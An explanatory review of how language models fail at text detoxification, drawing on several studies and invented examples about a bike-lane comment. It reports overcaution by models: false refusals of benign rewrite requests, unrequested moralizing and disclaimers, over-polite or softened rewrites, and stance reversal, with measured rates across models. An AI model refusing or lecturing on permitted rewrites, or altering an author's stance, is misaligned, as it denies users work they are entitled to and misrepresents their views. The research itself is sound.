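# Moralizing, over-politeness and stance drift when language models detoxify text

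## What should a detoxified rewrite keep, and how does it fail?

Text detoxification is the task of rewriting an offensive message, such as a comment full of insults or swearing, so that it makes the same point in words that a forum or chat service would accept. Researchers class it as text style transfer, which means changing how a text sounds without changing what it means. Turning casual prose into formal prose is another example. Large language models can detoxify a text from a one-line request, and they usually remove the offence. But they also tend to lecture the author or turn anger into courtesy, and sometimes they weaken or even reverse the author's opinion.

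Studies define toxicity differently. El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Comparable Toxicity Lexicons in Prompt Instructions for Multilingual Text Detoxification*, define it narrowly as vulgar or profane wording, whether or not it attacks anybody. By that definition, a film fan's delighted comment about a movie is toxic if it contains swearing. Hate speech, which attacks people for traits such as race or religion, is a separate category, though some detoxification studies test that too.

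### The three requirements

Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, collected human-written pairs of toxic and clean sentences in five languages. They used three criteria that most of the field shares: the new text must be non-toxic, preserve as much of the content as possible, and be as fluent as the original. A rewrite of a comment full of typos therefore doesn't have to be polished, and the guidelines that El Attar and colleagues describe allow minor mistakes, depending on the input.

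People who follow these rules mostly rephrase or delete the offensive phrase. Dementieva and colleagues had GPT-4 (May 2024 version) compare toxic sentences with their human rewrites and describe the edits, using 1,000 pairs in each of nine languages. In English, 60% of the edits rephrased a toxic phrase, 27% deleted one and 13% inserted something new. In Chinese, only 2% were insertions. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because a model labeled the edits, but insertions were the rarest kind in every language.

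Preserving the content is the hard part of detoxifying text, and even human writers sometimes fail at it. One of the five worked examples in a prompt from *Text Detoxification* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a sentence accusing the Catholic Church of welcoming an unrepentant rapist more readily than a married homosexual. The sample rewrite, "The church is full of unrighteous people", is milder but drops that accusation.

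Researchers also disagree about whether tone is part of the content. The rewriter's job is usually defined as neutralizing style, and anger is arguably part of style. But Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, treat anger, sarcasm and dissatisfaction as part of what the author means. Their example is a customer who complains about a slow delivery and uses words like "trash" and "idiot". A keyword filter blocks the complaint. A polite rewrite gets through, but the support agent misreads how the customer feels. Only a rewrite that removes the insults but keeps the anger gets the problem dealt with. This is an illustration, not a measurement, but it seems right for complaints, and also for politics, where readers often need to know how angry people are.

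### How a model gets the job, and where people use the result

A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests and good answers so that it can carry out written instructions. To detoxify a comment, a user writes a request, called a prompt, and pastes the comment into it.

The plain prompt that El Attar and colleagues tested is "Detoxify the sentence", followed by the text. In a longer prompt, Yu and colleagues told the model to remove insults, threats, hatred and similar content, to keep the original viewpoint and emotional tone, and to output only the revised sentence. They also told it to remove "politically sensitive material" and "impolite expressions". A model that follows those two instructions literally can hardly keep the viewpoint and tone of an angry political comment. So when a model overdoes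 the detoxification, the prompt may be part of the cause.

The longest-standing proposal for using such rewrites is a tool that suggests a more civil version of a comment before the user posts it, as Laugier, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers*. Dementieva and colleagues and El Attar and colleagues both want the rewrite to remain a suggestion, partly because automatic correction raises free-speech objections.

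Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced automatic rephrasing of profanity in the gaming platform's chat. For example, "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" Other players used to see a row of hash marks instead. Everyone in the chat gets a notice that the message was rephrased, and the sender still faces the usual penalties for repeated swearing.

Researchers also clean datasets this way. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that rewrites toxic text in a dataset and tries to keep its meaning. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o mini replaces the human writers who used to produce pairs of toxic and clean sentences. A prompt for cleaning a Tatar dataset in *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) illustrates how narrow a rewrite people want. The model must leave non-toxic parts unchanged and must not correct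 the author's errors or add explanations.

A bad rewrite does more harm in some of these settings than in others. An author who sees a poor suggestion can ignore it. In a live chat, the message has already gone out, and in a dataset of thousands of sentences, perhaps nobody will compare the rewrite with the original.

### One comment, rewritten well and badly

Take an invented comment from a local news site: "This bike lane plan is idiotic and the council are morons for passing it."

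It harshly criticizes the plan and blames the council, and the writer is plainly angry. The toxic spans (the words that carry the offence) are "morons" and perhaps "idiotic", which a lenient moderator would allow because it describes a plan rather than a person. The table gives a faithful rewrite, then one invented example of each kind of failure.

| Result | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| Faithful | This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. |
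| Moralizing | This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. Let's remember, though, that councillors are people too and that respectful debate gets better results. |
| Over-politeness | With the greatest respect to our hard-working council, I am afraid this bike lane plan is terrible and you should never have passed it. |
| Softened stance | This bike lane plan has some weak points and the council rushed it a bit. |
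| Reversed stance | This bike lane plan is clever and the council were right to pass it. |
| Over-editing | Local officials got it badly wrong when they approved such a dreadful cycling scheme. |
| Residual harm | This bike lane plan is bad and the council haven't a brain cell between them for passing it. |

Even the faithful version drops the claim that the councillors are stupid. It is reasonable to treat that claim as the offence and the rest as the message, but this is a judgement, and when a comment is only an insult, it leaves nothing to keep.

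Moralizing means telling the author or the reader how people ought to speak or think. The lecture can appear inside the rewrite, as it does here, or beside it as a note or disclaimer. Putting it inside is worse, because a platform that posts the text automatically would publish the lecture under the author's name. The prompts used by Yu and colleagues and by the Tatar project forbid explanations, presumably because models add them without being asked.

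The over-polite version, by contrast, still calls the plan terrible and blames the council, but the furious speaker now sounds formal and deferential. A check on topic and opinion alone would miss this change. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) reports a similar pattern in messages that people had language models polish. Polishing reduced hostility and rudeness but preserved topic and sentiment.

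Stance is the position a text takes for or against something, and how strongly it takes it. Stance drift is any change in stance between the original and the rewrite, with reversal as the extreme case. Drift can also make an opinion stronger. El Attar and colleagues reproduce a human-written pair in which a Spanish author complains crudely that the country is going down the drain, and the rewrite makes the bleaker claim that "nothing can save this country".

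Over-editing means changing more of a text than removing the offence requires. The example in the table keeps the opinion and much of the force, but it replaces the council with the vaguer "local officials" and the plan with a "cycling scheme". Each needless replacement risks losing a detail, and the author may no longer recognize the sentence.

A rewrite can fail in several of these ways at once. For example, "I have some concerns about the bike lane plan and hope the council will reconsider" is too polite and too weak, and it shares only a few words with the original.

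### Why caution in one direction costs something in the other

The opposite failure is residual harm, where an attack remains after the offensive words are removed. The last row of the table contains no word that a list of insults would catch, but it calls the councillors stupid as clearly as "morons" did. A rewriter who replaces only the listed words will miss attacks like this. Rewriting freely until nothing hostile remains will remove them, but it is also more likely to weaken the opinion.

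Two systems from 2024 that Yu and colleagues tested on 671 English sentences show the tradeoff between removing offensive language and keeping the meaning. DetoxLLM was trained on rewrites by ChatGPT. A toxicity classifier, a model that judges whether a text is offensive, passed 95% of its output, but its similarity score, an automatic estimate of shared meaning, was only 59 out of 100. YOPO, which uses a smaller and older model, scored 89 on similarity, but the classifier passed only 82% of its output. Human rewrites scored 77 on similarity, and 96% of them passed the classifier. The highest possible similarity is not the goal either, because an unchanged copy of the insult would score highest.

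Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, found the same conflict when 31 annotators compared rewrites confined to the toxic spans with freer rewrites of the same text. Annotators who preferred the confined version mostly said that it avoided needless changes or kept the meaning. Those who preferred the freer version mostly said that the confined one left some toxicity behind or that the freer one removed it more effectively.

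### From specially trained systems to prompted models

Most of these failures predate chatbots. Laugier and colleagues cite a single predecessor, a 2018 system that often replaced a swear word with a filler such as "big". They had no pairs of toxic and clean comments to train their own system on, so they used Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments rated for toxicity, from some 50 English-language news sites. From it they took about 90,000 toxic sentences and a far larger number of civil ones.

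They then trained T5, an existing Google language model, on two tasks. In the first, the model had to fill in masked words in a sentence, given a label for the pile the sentence came from. In the second, it rewrote a sentence in the opposite style and then had to recover the original from its rewrite. To detoxify a comment after training, a user enters it with the label "civil".

Human raters judged 13% of 100 rewrites successful on all three requirements, compared with 5% or 6% for the earlier systems. Laugier and colleagues also examined 100 outputs by hand and identified three kinds of failure. They found supererogation, fluent and related but unnecessary extra text, in 17%, and hallucination, fluent text unrelated to the input, in 34%. They gave no count for the third, position reversal. In their example, someone had called a comment the "most idiotic post" they had ever read, and the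 system changed this to the "most important thing".

Their explanation is that the toxic comments in the training data were also the negative ones, so the model learned to associate civility with approval. The second exercise probably did little to prevent this, because it only tests whether the model can recover the original comment, and a model that always turns "idiotic" into "important" can also turn it back.

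Ruiter, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Social Media Content for Self-Supervised Style Transfer*, met the same problem with a system called 3ST, which learned from sentences in a toxic and a neutral collection that happened to resemble each other. In an error analysis of 100 test sentences, 39% of the rewrites were adequate. Another 14% reversed the stance, as when "Trump's a liar" became "Trump's a good man". Toxic content survived in 14%, 23% mixed words from the original with invented material, and 11% had faults of grammar or structure. Ruiter and colleagues also blamed the toxic collection for being more negative than the neutral one. Sentences that led to hallucinations averaged 21.9 words, compared with 8 for those with adequate rewrites. The bike lane comment, at 14 words, falls between the two.

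Prompted models don't need the two piles, so this source of reversal no longer applies directly. They also write better. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, produced grammatical sentences 96% of the time when its prompt included five worked examples, compared with 89% for ParaDetox, a 2022 model trained on human-written pairs. But ParaDetox scored higher on similarity, with 86 to Qwen's 75. Yu and colleagues observe that language models often restructure the whole input when a smaller change would do.

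Refusal also became a serious problem, though neither of the two older error analyses lists it. Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model from 2024, declined to rewrite 213 of the 671 sentences in the same test. Turning down a legitimate request because the input is toxic is called false refusal. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in all nine models tested on hate speech, at rates from 3% to 32%.

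Models still sometimes reverse the stance of a text when they rewrite it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports how often this happens in a related task, where models, including gpt-5.6-luna, improve human-written posts. A classifier assigned the stances, so some of the reversals may be classification errors.

Rewrites probably weaken a criticism more often than they reverse it. Anyone can see the error when a rewrite turns a liar into a good man, but "This bike lane plan has some weak points" reads like a normal comment, and a reader would need the original to notice that the author had meant something much stronger.

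## When do models lecture, warn or refuse instead of rewriting?

A reader can spot a lecture or a refusal without seeing the original comment, so these failures are easier to catch than a weakened opinion. Their harm varies widely, from a needless sentence before a good rewrite, which wastes a moment of the user's time, to a refusal, which gives the user no rewrite at all.

### From a preamble to a refusal

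The table gives invented replies to a request to detoxify the comment from the local news site, "This bike lane plan is idiotic and the council are morons for passing it." The replies run roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Form | What the model returns |
|---|---|
| Preamble | Here is a more respectful way to say that: This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. |
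| Disclaimer | This bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. (Note: personal attacks make it harder to have a productive discussion.) |
| Scolding in the author's voice | I know that name-calling is wrong and I should show more respect, but this bike lane plan is terrible and the council should never have passed it. |
| Counter-speech | Councillors have to balance the needs of everyone who uses the road, and it is unfair to call them morons. |
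| Partial refusal | This bike lane plan is terrible. I can't help with the remark about the council. |
| Full refusal | I'm sorry, but I can't help with this comment. |

Someone who asked for a suggestion can delete the preamble or the disclaimer. Scolding in the author's voice is harder to remove because the lecture is part of the sentence, and it makes authors apologize for something they may not regret.

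Counter-speech is a reply that challenges a hostile comment. It's reasonable to ask a model for counter-speech, but the reply in the table wasn't requested. It is addressed to the author, unlike a stance reversal, which still reads as the author's own opinion. If software posted the reply as a rewrite, the author would seem to be arguing with somebody who isn't there.

Real rewrites can be harder to classify. *LLM in the Loop*, the project in which GPT-4o mini replaced human writers, illustrates its method with the insult "Don't you have a brain?" and the rewrite "Could you please consider a different perspective?" The rewrite turns the insult into advice about how to think. In another sample, somebody swears at a user for meddling, and the rewrite tells the user that "it seems inappropriate to involve yourself". This case is borderline because the original was already telling someone off.

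A sample about the American politician Maxine Waters comes close to a partial refusal. The original says that Trump insulted Waters's intelligence but forgot to add several racist and sexist insults, which it then lists. The rewrite reports what Trump said and adds that he "did not include additional negative descriptors". It removes the insults but still mentions their absence, which would be odd in a real post.

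### How often nine models refused or moralized

The most detailed figures come from Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*. They gave every model a toxic text and the same instruction, "Detoxify the text while preserving the original meaning", with no other instructions and default settings.

The models were GPT-3.5 turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1 8B, and two Qwen, two Gemma and two Mistral models. The newest, such as Qwen3 30B and Gemma 3 27B, date from 2025. The roughly 47,000 English texts came from Davidson, which contains tweets; HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and Gab; and ParaDetox, a 2022 dataset that pairs toxic sentences with human-written rewrites.

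Im and colleagues call a request admissible if the instruction is benign, however toxic the text may be. An instruction to endorse hatred or incite harm would be inadmissible. They define a full refusal as an output that doesn't carry out an admissible request, and a partial refusal as a rewrite with unnecessary safety warnings or moralizing. Their partial refusal is broader than the one in the table because it also covers the disclaimer and the scolding. Their refusal rates count both kinds.

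On ParaDetox, refusal rates ranged from 3.7% for Mixtral, the larger Mistral model, to 20.1% for Gemma 3 27B. On Davidson, they ranged from 2.7% for Qwen3 30B to 16.9% for the smaller Mistral model. Rates were highest on HateXplain, including 19.4% for GPT-3.5, 26.4% for the smaller Mistral model and 32.5% for Mixtral. Mixtral had the lowest rate on ParaDetox but the highest on HateXplain, so no single figure describes how often a model refuses. Larger models didn't reliably refuse less often.

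Phi-4, a Microsoft language model, classified each output as either a successful rewrite or one with unnecessary moral advice or judgmental language. Two people then checked 200 outputs, half of which Phi-4 had flagged. Phi-4 matched their joint verdict on 87% of the sample.

That is respectable for an automatic judge, but it leaves the low rates rather uncertain. If the 26 errors were split equally between flagged and unflagged outputs, 13% of the outputs that Phi-4 passed would be refusals or lectures, and a model with a reported rate of 5% would have a true rate of about 17%. If nearly all the errors were false alarms, the true rates would be lower than reported.

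### Which comments set it off

To see which topics raise the risk, Im and colleagues divided each topic's share of the false refusals by its share of the whole collection. A ratio of 1 means that models falsely refuse comments on the topic about as often as comments overall. Nationality had the highest average ratio, at 1.63, followed by religion at 1.49 and political ideology at 1.36. At nationality's ratio, a topic that made up 10% of the collection would make up about 16% of the false refusals. All three topics had ratios above 1 in all nine models.

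Comments about gender and sex had a ratio of only 0.81. Comments about sexual orientation were overrepresented on average, but their ratio was 1.43 for GPT-4o mini and 0.70 for Mixtral.

These ratios don't show that mentioning a group causes the refusal. Comments about nationality may be nastier than comments about body type, and in almost every comparison the refused texts scored higher on a toxicity classifier than the average text in their collection. A better test would change only the group in an otherwise identical comment.

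The length and grammatical complexity of a comment made no consistent difference. Swearing seems to matter less than one might expect. Only about 20% of the refused HateXplain texts contained a swear word, compared with about 50% for Davidson and 60% for ParaDetox. But the collections also differ in how much swearing they contain, so these shares alone aren't enough to determine how much swearing matters.

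Im and colleagues also tested five of the models, or closely related ones, in French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Korean. Rates were lower than in English in most of these languages, though Gemma 2 9B exceeded 40% in Spanish. Political ideology was the most overrepresented topic in every language except German. This is a problem for using such a tool on political comments, where losing the author's message arguably matters most.

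The study's definition of a false refusal is too broad, though. It covers every refusal, because every model received the same benign instruction, but some of the texts were probably non-detoxifiable, meaning that the message itself is offensive and no harmless rewrite can preserve it. If a comment says only that people from some country are vermin, a model can't remove the offence and keep the meaning. Declining, ideally with a short explanation, seems better than inventing a milder opinion for the author.

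### What happened when GPT-4o mini replaced human writers

*LLM in the Loop* reports that models refused some requests while the researchers were building ParaDeHate, a dataset of hateful posts and their detoxified rewrites. In an initial test on 20 toxic sentences, GPT-4o rewrote 14 and GPT-4o mini rewrote 16. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini on that basis, though a difference of two sentences is weak evidence.

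They then collected 11,905 posts that earlier annotators had labeled as hate speech. GPT-4o mini failed to rewrite 4,103 of them, or 34%. A second, longer prompt produced rewrites for only 474 of these. The researchers dropped the remaining 3,629 posts, about 30% of the collection, and kept 8,276 pairs. They describe the 4,103 failures as refusals, but the dropped posts and kept pairs add up to the whole collection, so the 4,103 may include some posts that failed the later quality checks.

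For comparison, Im and colleagues found that the same model refused or moralized on about 12% of the HateXplain texts. Their selection included posts that were merely offensive, whereas ParaDeHate used only posts labeled as hate speech. The prompts also differed, so it's hard to say how much of the difference in rates comes from the texts.

The researchers suggest that the posts they dropped may be meaningless or "inherently irredeemable in terms of toxicity". They point out that human writers also leave some texts unchanged because they can't separate the meaning from the offence. But a model's refusal is weak evidence that a text can't be detoxified. GPT-4o mini rewrote 474 posts at the second attempt, after the first had failed. Somebody would have to read the other 3,629 to find out how many a person could rewrite.

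Dropping the posts that GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite also makes the dataset easier than real moderation. A model trained on ParaDeHate therefore gets few examples of the kind of post most likely to cause trouble.

The quality checks could miss a lecture. GPT-4o mini answered two yes-or-no questions about each of its own rewrites: whether the rewrite kept the core meaning and whether it was still toxic. Neither question covers moralizing. The rewrite in which the author apologizes for name-calling keeps the original opinion and contains no insults, so it could well pass both checks.

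### The missing count of lectures

None of these figures measures lectures alone. Im and colleagues define moralizing rewrites separately but count them together with full refusals. *LLM in the Loop* counts only the posts that GPT-4o mini failed to rewrite, and Yu and colleagues' figure for Llama-3.1-8B covers only refusals.

Refusals and needless reminders need different responses. If one model refuses 10% of requests and another adds a needless reminder to 10% of otherwise good rewrites, Im and colleagues would give them the same score, while counting only refusals would give the second model a perfect score. A writer would much prefer the second model. The operator of an automatic chat filter might prefer the first, because software can detect an empty result more easily than an added reminder.

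Counter-speech is also missing from the counts. A judge that looks for moral advice would probably flag most of it, but would count it together with one-line disclaimers.

The ParaDeHate prompt bans "commentary, disclaimers, or explanations", and the prompts from Yu and colleagues and the Tatar project also ban unrequested notes. These bans don't show how often the problem occurs, but someone could measure that with fairly little effort by sorting a few hundred outputs into the six forms in the table.

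### Why models do this

The best-supported explanation is that the toxic text itself triggers the refusal, even though the user only wants to clean it up. Im and colleagues used the same instruction for every text, so when a model rewrote one text and refused to rewrite another, the difference must have come from the text or from randomness in the model's output. Refusals clustered among the more toxic texts, which randomness alone wouldn't explain.

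It is less clear what the model is reacting to. It may not distinguish text the user supplies from text the user is asking it to write. Or it may identify the task correctly and be reacting to the request to restate a hateful message in nicer words. The second reaction would be reasonable for some hate speech but not for the bike lane comment. Refusal rates don't show which explanation is correct.

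Im and colleagues attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. Developers use it partly to teach models to turn down dangerous requests, and models may then treat harmless requests that contain ugly words the same way. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, which would require comparing the same model before and after safety training.

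There is even less direct evidence that training also teaches models to voice disapproval. Perhaps the people who compared the answers preferred those with a gentle warning next to offensive material, and the model learned to add one. Without separate counts of lectures, nobody can check whether they become more common after such training.

The prompt may also contribute. The second ParaDeHate prompt requires "clear, empathetic, and inclusive speech" that keeps the author's intent. A model trying to make a furious post empathetic may add moral instruction. Prompts may affect refusals too. Llama-3.1-8B refused to rewrite 32% of the sentences under the longer prompt that Yu and colleagues used. Under the one-line prompt, refusals and lectures together made up no more than 20.1% of any model's responses on ParaDetox. The choice of sentences may explain part of that difference.

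### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec. In October 2026, it reorganized them around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage relevant to lecturing, in which OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". OpenAI's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may mention the possible regret when appropriate and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts.

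An angry comment is much like an angry email, so the passage seems to let a model ask, alongside its rewrite, whether the author really wants to blame the council, but not quietly remove the blame because the author will probably be grateful tomorrow. The passage discourages a model from deciding for the author, but it doesn't ban every warning.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec also told models to comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content that users supply, according to the rules listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Detoxifying a pasted comment is clearly such a transformation. Mowshowitz considers the 2026 version similar in practice to the one before it, so the principle probably still holds.

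Users can change many of the defaults. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) let context alone override as many instructions as possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic". For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the default against swearing. By the same logic, a request for a rewrite that stays angry should override any default towards courtesy.

The 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec could make unwanted politeness either less or more likely. It retires most of the detailed style rules, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on what users prefer. But the revision also adds a default of following relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model could take that as a reason to make an angry comment polite,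 even if the forum's norms allow anger.

The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges, in a line quoted by KIberblick, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The two OpenAI models that Im and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 turbo and GPT-4o mini, are much older than the 2026 revision, so their refusal rates can't show whether the new wording has reduced lecturing.

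## How much do models soften an author's tone?

A rewrite can avoid lecturing and keep the author's opinion but still hide how the author feels. In the late-delivery example from Wang and colleagues, the support agent mistakes the polite rewrite for a suggestion. A busy agent will presumably deal with complaints first, so the added courtesy could delay the customer's answer.

Removing insults unavoidably makes a text sound less angry, because insults are one of the ways people show anger. The bike lane comment will sound a little calmer without "morons", however carefully someone rewrites it. But the rewriter doesn't need to add "With the greatest respect".

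### A test of 17 models in Chinese

The most direct measurements come from ToxiRewriteCN, a dataset of 1,556 Chinese examples that Wang and colleagues built to test whether rewrites keep the author's emotion. Each example contains a toxic text, a rewrite that human annotators approved, and labels for the toxic spans. The researchers left out hate speech and targeted abuse and looked for texts that offend through anger, sarcasm or frustration. The most common toxic word is the Chinese for "disgusting", which appears 230 times. The texts are fairly mild, so a faithful rewrite should usually be possible.

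Qwen-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, drafted rewrites of 5,132 texts for the dataset. It was prompted to make the language more civil while preserving the emotional tone and changing only the toxic parts. Three annotators then discarded 2,856 texts as too toxic and 709 as not toxic. They corrected 1,085 (69%) of the remaining 1,567 drafts and accepted the other 482 unchanged. A final check removed 11 more examples.

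That 69% of drafts were corrected is a high share, given that the prompt explicitly asked for the desired output. But the count doesn't separate drafts that were too polite from drafts that were still offensive, so it doesn't show how many were too polite.

Wang and colleagues then gave 17 models from 2024 and 2025 the same prompt, which had instructions but no worked examples. One Qwen model appears twice, apparently with and without its reasoning mode. A classifier sorted the rewrites into toxic, neutral and polite. "Neutral" covers rewrites that keep the author's emotion without the abuse, so a neutral rewrite can still be furious.

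The table gives the results for four of the models. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-o1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Llama3-8B is a small open model from Meta.

| Model | Polite | Neutral | Still toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.3% | 57.8% | 20.9% |
| GPT-o1 | 4.8% | 56.8% | 38.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 21.5% | 43.4% | 35.0% |

GPT-o1's rewrites were polite a third as often as GPT-4o's, but they stayed toxic twice as often. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar to GPT-o1, with 5.0% of its rewrites polite and 36.4% toxic. The results from these three models alone might suggest that developers have to choose between excessive politeness and remaining toxicity.

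Llama3-8B is the exception to the tradeoff between removing toxicity and avoiding excessive politeness. Its rewrites were polite about as often as DeepSeek-R1's and toxic nearly as often as GPT-o1's, while GPT-4o's were less often polite and less often toxic. So a model can also do poorly on both measures because it is worse at the task. A weak model may miss the insult in one comment and make the next too polite.

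The toxic shares are probably too high, though. Wang and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-o1's rewrites contained none of the words they had labeled toxic, yet the classifier called 38.5% of the rewrites toxic. They attribute this to GPT-o1's emotionally intense rewrites, which the classifier tends to flag. If they are right, some of the rewrites counted as failures did what the task called for. Others may still be harmful even without the labeled words. Finding out which is more common would require reading the flagged rewrites.

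The polite shares may understate softening, because none of the classifier's three categories is for a rewrite that is merely flat. If a model turned the bike lane comment into "I disagree with the bike lane plan", the anger would be gone, but the classifier could easily count it as neutral because it contains no courtesy.

### Emoji, homophones and conversations

Chinese writers often get past word filters by replacing part of an insult with an emoji or a character that sounds the same. ToxiRewriteCN includes some of these disguised insults, along with toxic replies in short exchanges and longer conversations. The next table gives the polite share, then the toxic share.

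| Kind of text | Examples | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-o1 | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sentence | 819 | 15% / 6% | 25% / 9% | 6% / 20% | 12% / 35% |
| Emoji | 49 | 8% / 41% | 8% / 33% | 2% / 69% | 6% / 67% |
| Homophone | 39 | 18% / 41% | 8% / 38% | 3% / 67% | 15% / 46% |
| Single-turn dialogue | 615 | 15% / 29% | 18% / 34% | 3% / 57% | 35% / 30% |
| Multi-turn dialogue | 34 | 3% / 59% | 15% / 29% | 0% / 82% | 38% / 53% |

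When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rewrote plain sentences, their main fault was excess politeness. Their rewrites were too polite more than twice as often as they were toxic. Plain sentences are also the closest case to ordinary online comments, so the overall averages understate the problem of excess politeness there.

Disguised insults mostly caused the opposite failure, with all four models leaving far more toxicity in the text, presumably because they didn't detect the insults. Wang and colleagues point out that politeness didn't generally rise along with the remaining toxicity.

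Llama3-8B's polite share was 12% on plain sentences and 35% in single-turn dialogue, and the dialogue result accounts for most of its high average. Wang and colleagues describe the over-polite rewrites as resembling customer service. Perhaps dialogue input makes a small model respond like a helpful assistant, but the study didn't test this.

The emoji, homophone and multi-turn results come from very few examples, so they are much less reliable than the results from the two large sets. In the multi-turn set, each conversation accounts for about 3 percentage points, so GPT-4o's 3% is a single polite rewrite.

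### Do people want the angrier version?

Wang and colleagues also ran a preference test on 100 examples. For each one, annotators saw a neutral and a polite rewrite of the same text, written by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, in random order. They chose the neutral rewrite 79 times and the polite one 21 times.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because participants were told to choose the version that better preserved the author's intent while removing the toxicity. A rewrite that adds courtesy the author never expressed is almost bound to lose by that standard. The test does confirm that people notice the added courtesy and mostly regard it as a change to the message. It doesn't show which version they would rather read in a comment section or which one the author would post, and a moderator might well prefer the polite one.

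Perhaps more surprisingly, the polite version won 21 times even on that question. Some neutral rewrites may have had other faults, such as a missing detail.

In an additional test, Wang and colleagues asked two native speakers who were new to the task to rewrite 30 of the texts from the same prompt. The classifier rated a high share of their rewrites neutral and very few toxic, and the two speakers controlled tone clearly better than the models did. Novices could apparently remove the abuse without also removing the anger, though with only 30 texts the size of their advantage over the models is uncertain.

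### Softening that nobody asked for

Those results come from prompts that asked for a cleaner text, so a model may have become polite because it took "civil" to mean "courteous". Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) ruled this out in *What's Taboo for You?* by asking GPT-4o mini only to "Paraphrase the following sentence", with no instruction about style or offensive language.

The researchers first collected 599 expressions from slang and other dictionaries, with an emphasis on slurs about race, sexuality and gender. They then found 23,347 sentences from the web containing them, and the model paraphrased each sentence three times, for 70,041 outputs in total. In one example, a writer greets someone with "Hey" and a homophobic slur before asking a crudely worded question about HIV. One paraphrase begins "Hello, individual" and asks about "oral sex".

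Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated a sample of 1,250 originals, each with one of its paraphrases. They didn't know which sentences came from the model. They used four levels:

1. Formal or polite
2. Informal
3. Derogatory, which covers insults and demeaning language
4. Taboo, which covers obscene or forbidden language

Ferrara and colleagues measured the shift by subtracting each original sentence's level from its paraphrase's level, then averaging the differences for each starting level. If one taboo sentence became informal (a change of −2) and another stayed taboo (0), the average shift for taboo sentences would be −1.

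After paraphrasing, taboo sentences fell by an average of 1.7 levels, derogatory sentences by 0.87 and informal sentences by 0.38, while formal sentences rose by 0.16. Only 16% of taboo sentences stayed taboo, while 87% of formal sentences stayed formal.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the model changed nothing. Taboo sentences are at the top of the scale and formal ones at the bottom, so any disagreement between raters about them pushes the averages towards the middle. But rating errors alone should produce about as many moves up as down between any two levels. Ferrara and colleagues tested for that balance and found far more moves down, so the softening is real, although the averages may be somewhat inflated.

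A model that paraphrases a derogatory sentence as an informal one has done what a good detoxifier should do, although nobody asked it to detoxify, but one that makes the sentence formal or polite has gone too far. The averages and the published percentages together imply that about 31% of derogatory sentences and 17% of taboo ones became formal or polite. These shares are rough, and some of the paraphrases may be plain rather than polite, because the scale has no level for prose that is neither casual nor refined.

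GPT-4o mini directly refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3%), far below its failure rate on the hateful posts in ParaDeHate. Comparing the two rates isn't a fair test of the two prompts, because the texts were very different, since a sentence can contain a slur without attacking anyone. But GPT-4o mini also quietly changed most of the offensive sentences in these requests, which a count of refusals would miss.

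Ferrara and colleagues had no other paraphraser for comparison, which matters because almost any substitute for a slur is milder than the slur. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* includes a suitable control. Its researchers translated messages into German and back with ordinary translation software, which rewords text but isn't trained to be polite. They measured how well an automatic reader could still rank the messages by toxicity, as a percentage of how well it ranked the originals.

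Back-translation changed 21% of the words and word pieces and preserved 92% of that ability. Qwen2.5-7B, asked to polish the messages, changed a similar 25% but preserved only 76%. Llama-3.1-8B changed 36% and preserved 42%. So rewording alone doesn't explain most of the softening in these models, though "polish" may itself imply a request for more polite wording.

### Trained habit or prompt wording?

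The prompt's wording and the choice of model both seem to matter. In ToxiRewriteCN, the share of polite rewrites ranged from 4.8% to 21.5% across models given the same prompt, so the wording can't explain that difference.

Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to the same kind of safety training that Im and colleagues blame for refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is confirmed because both groups tested only finished models.

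Better evidence suggests that over-politeness is a habit rather than a lack of skill. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 1,000 of their examples and tested it on the other 556. Its share of neutral rewrites rose from 45% to 67%. A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught the model to tell anger from abuse, so it could probably already do so.

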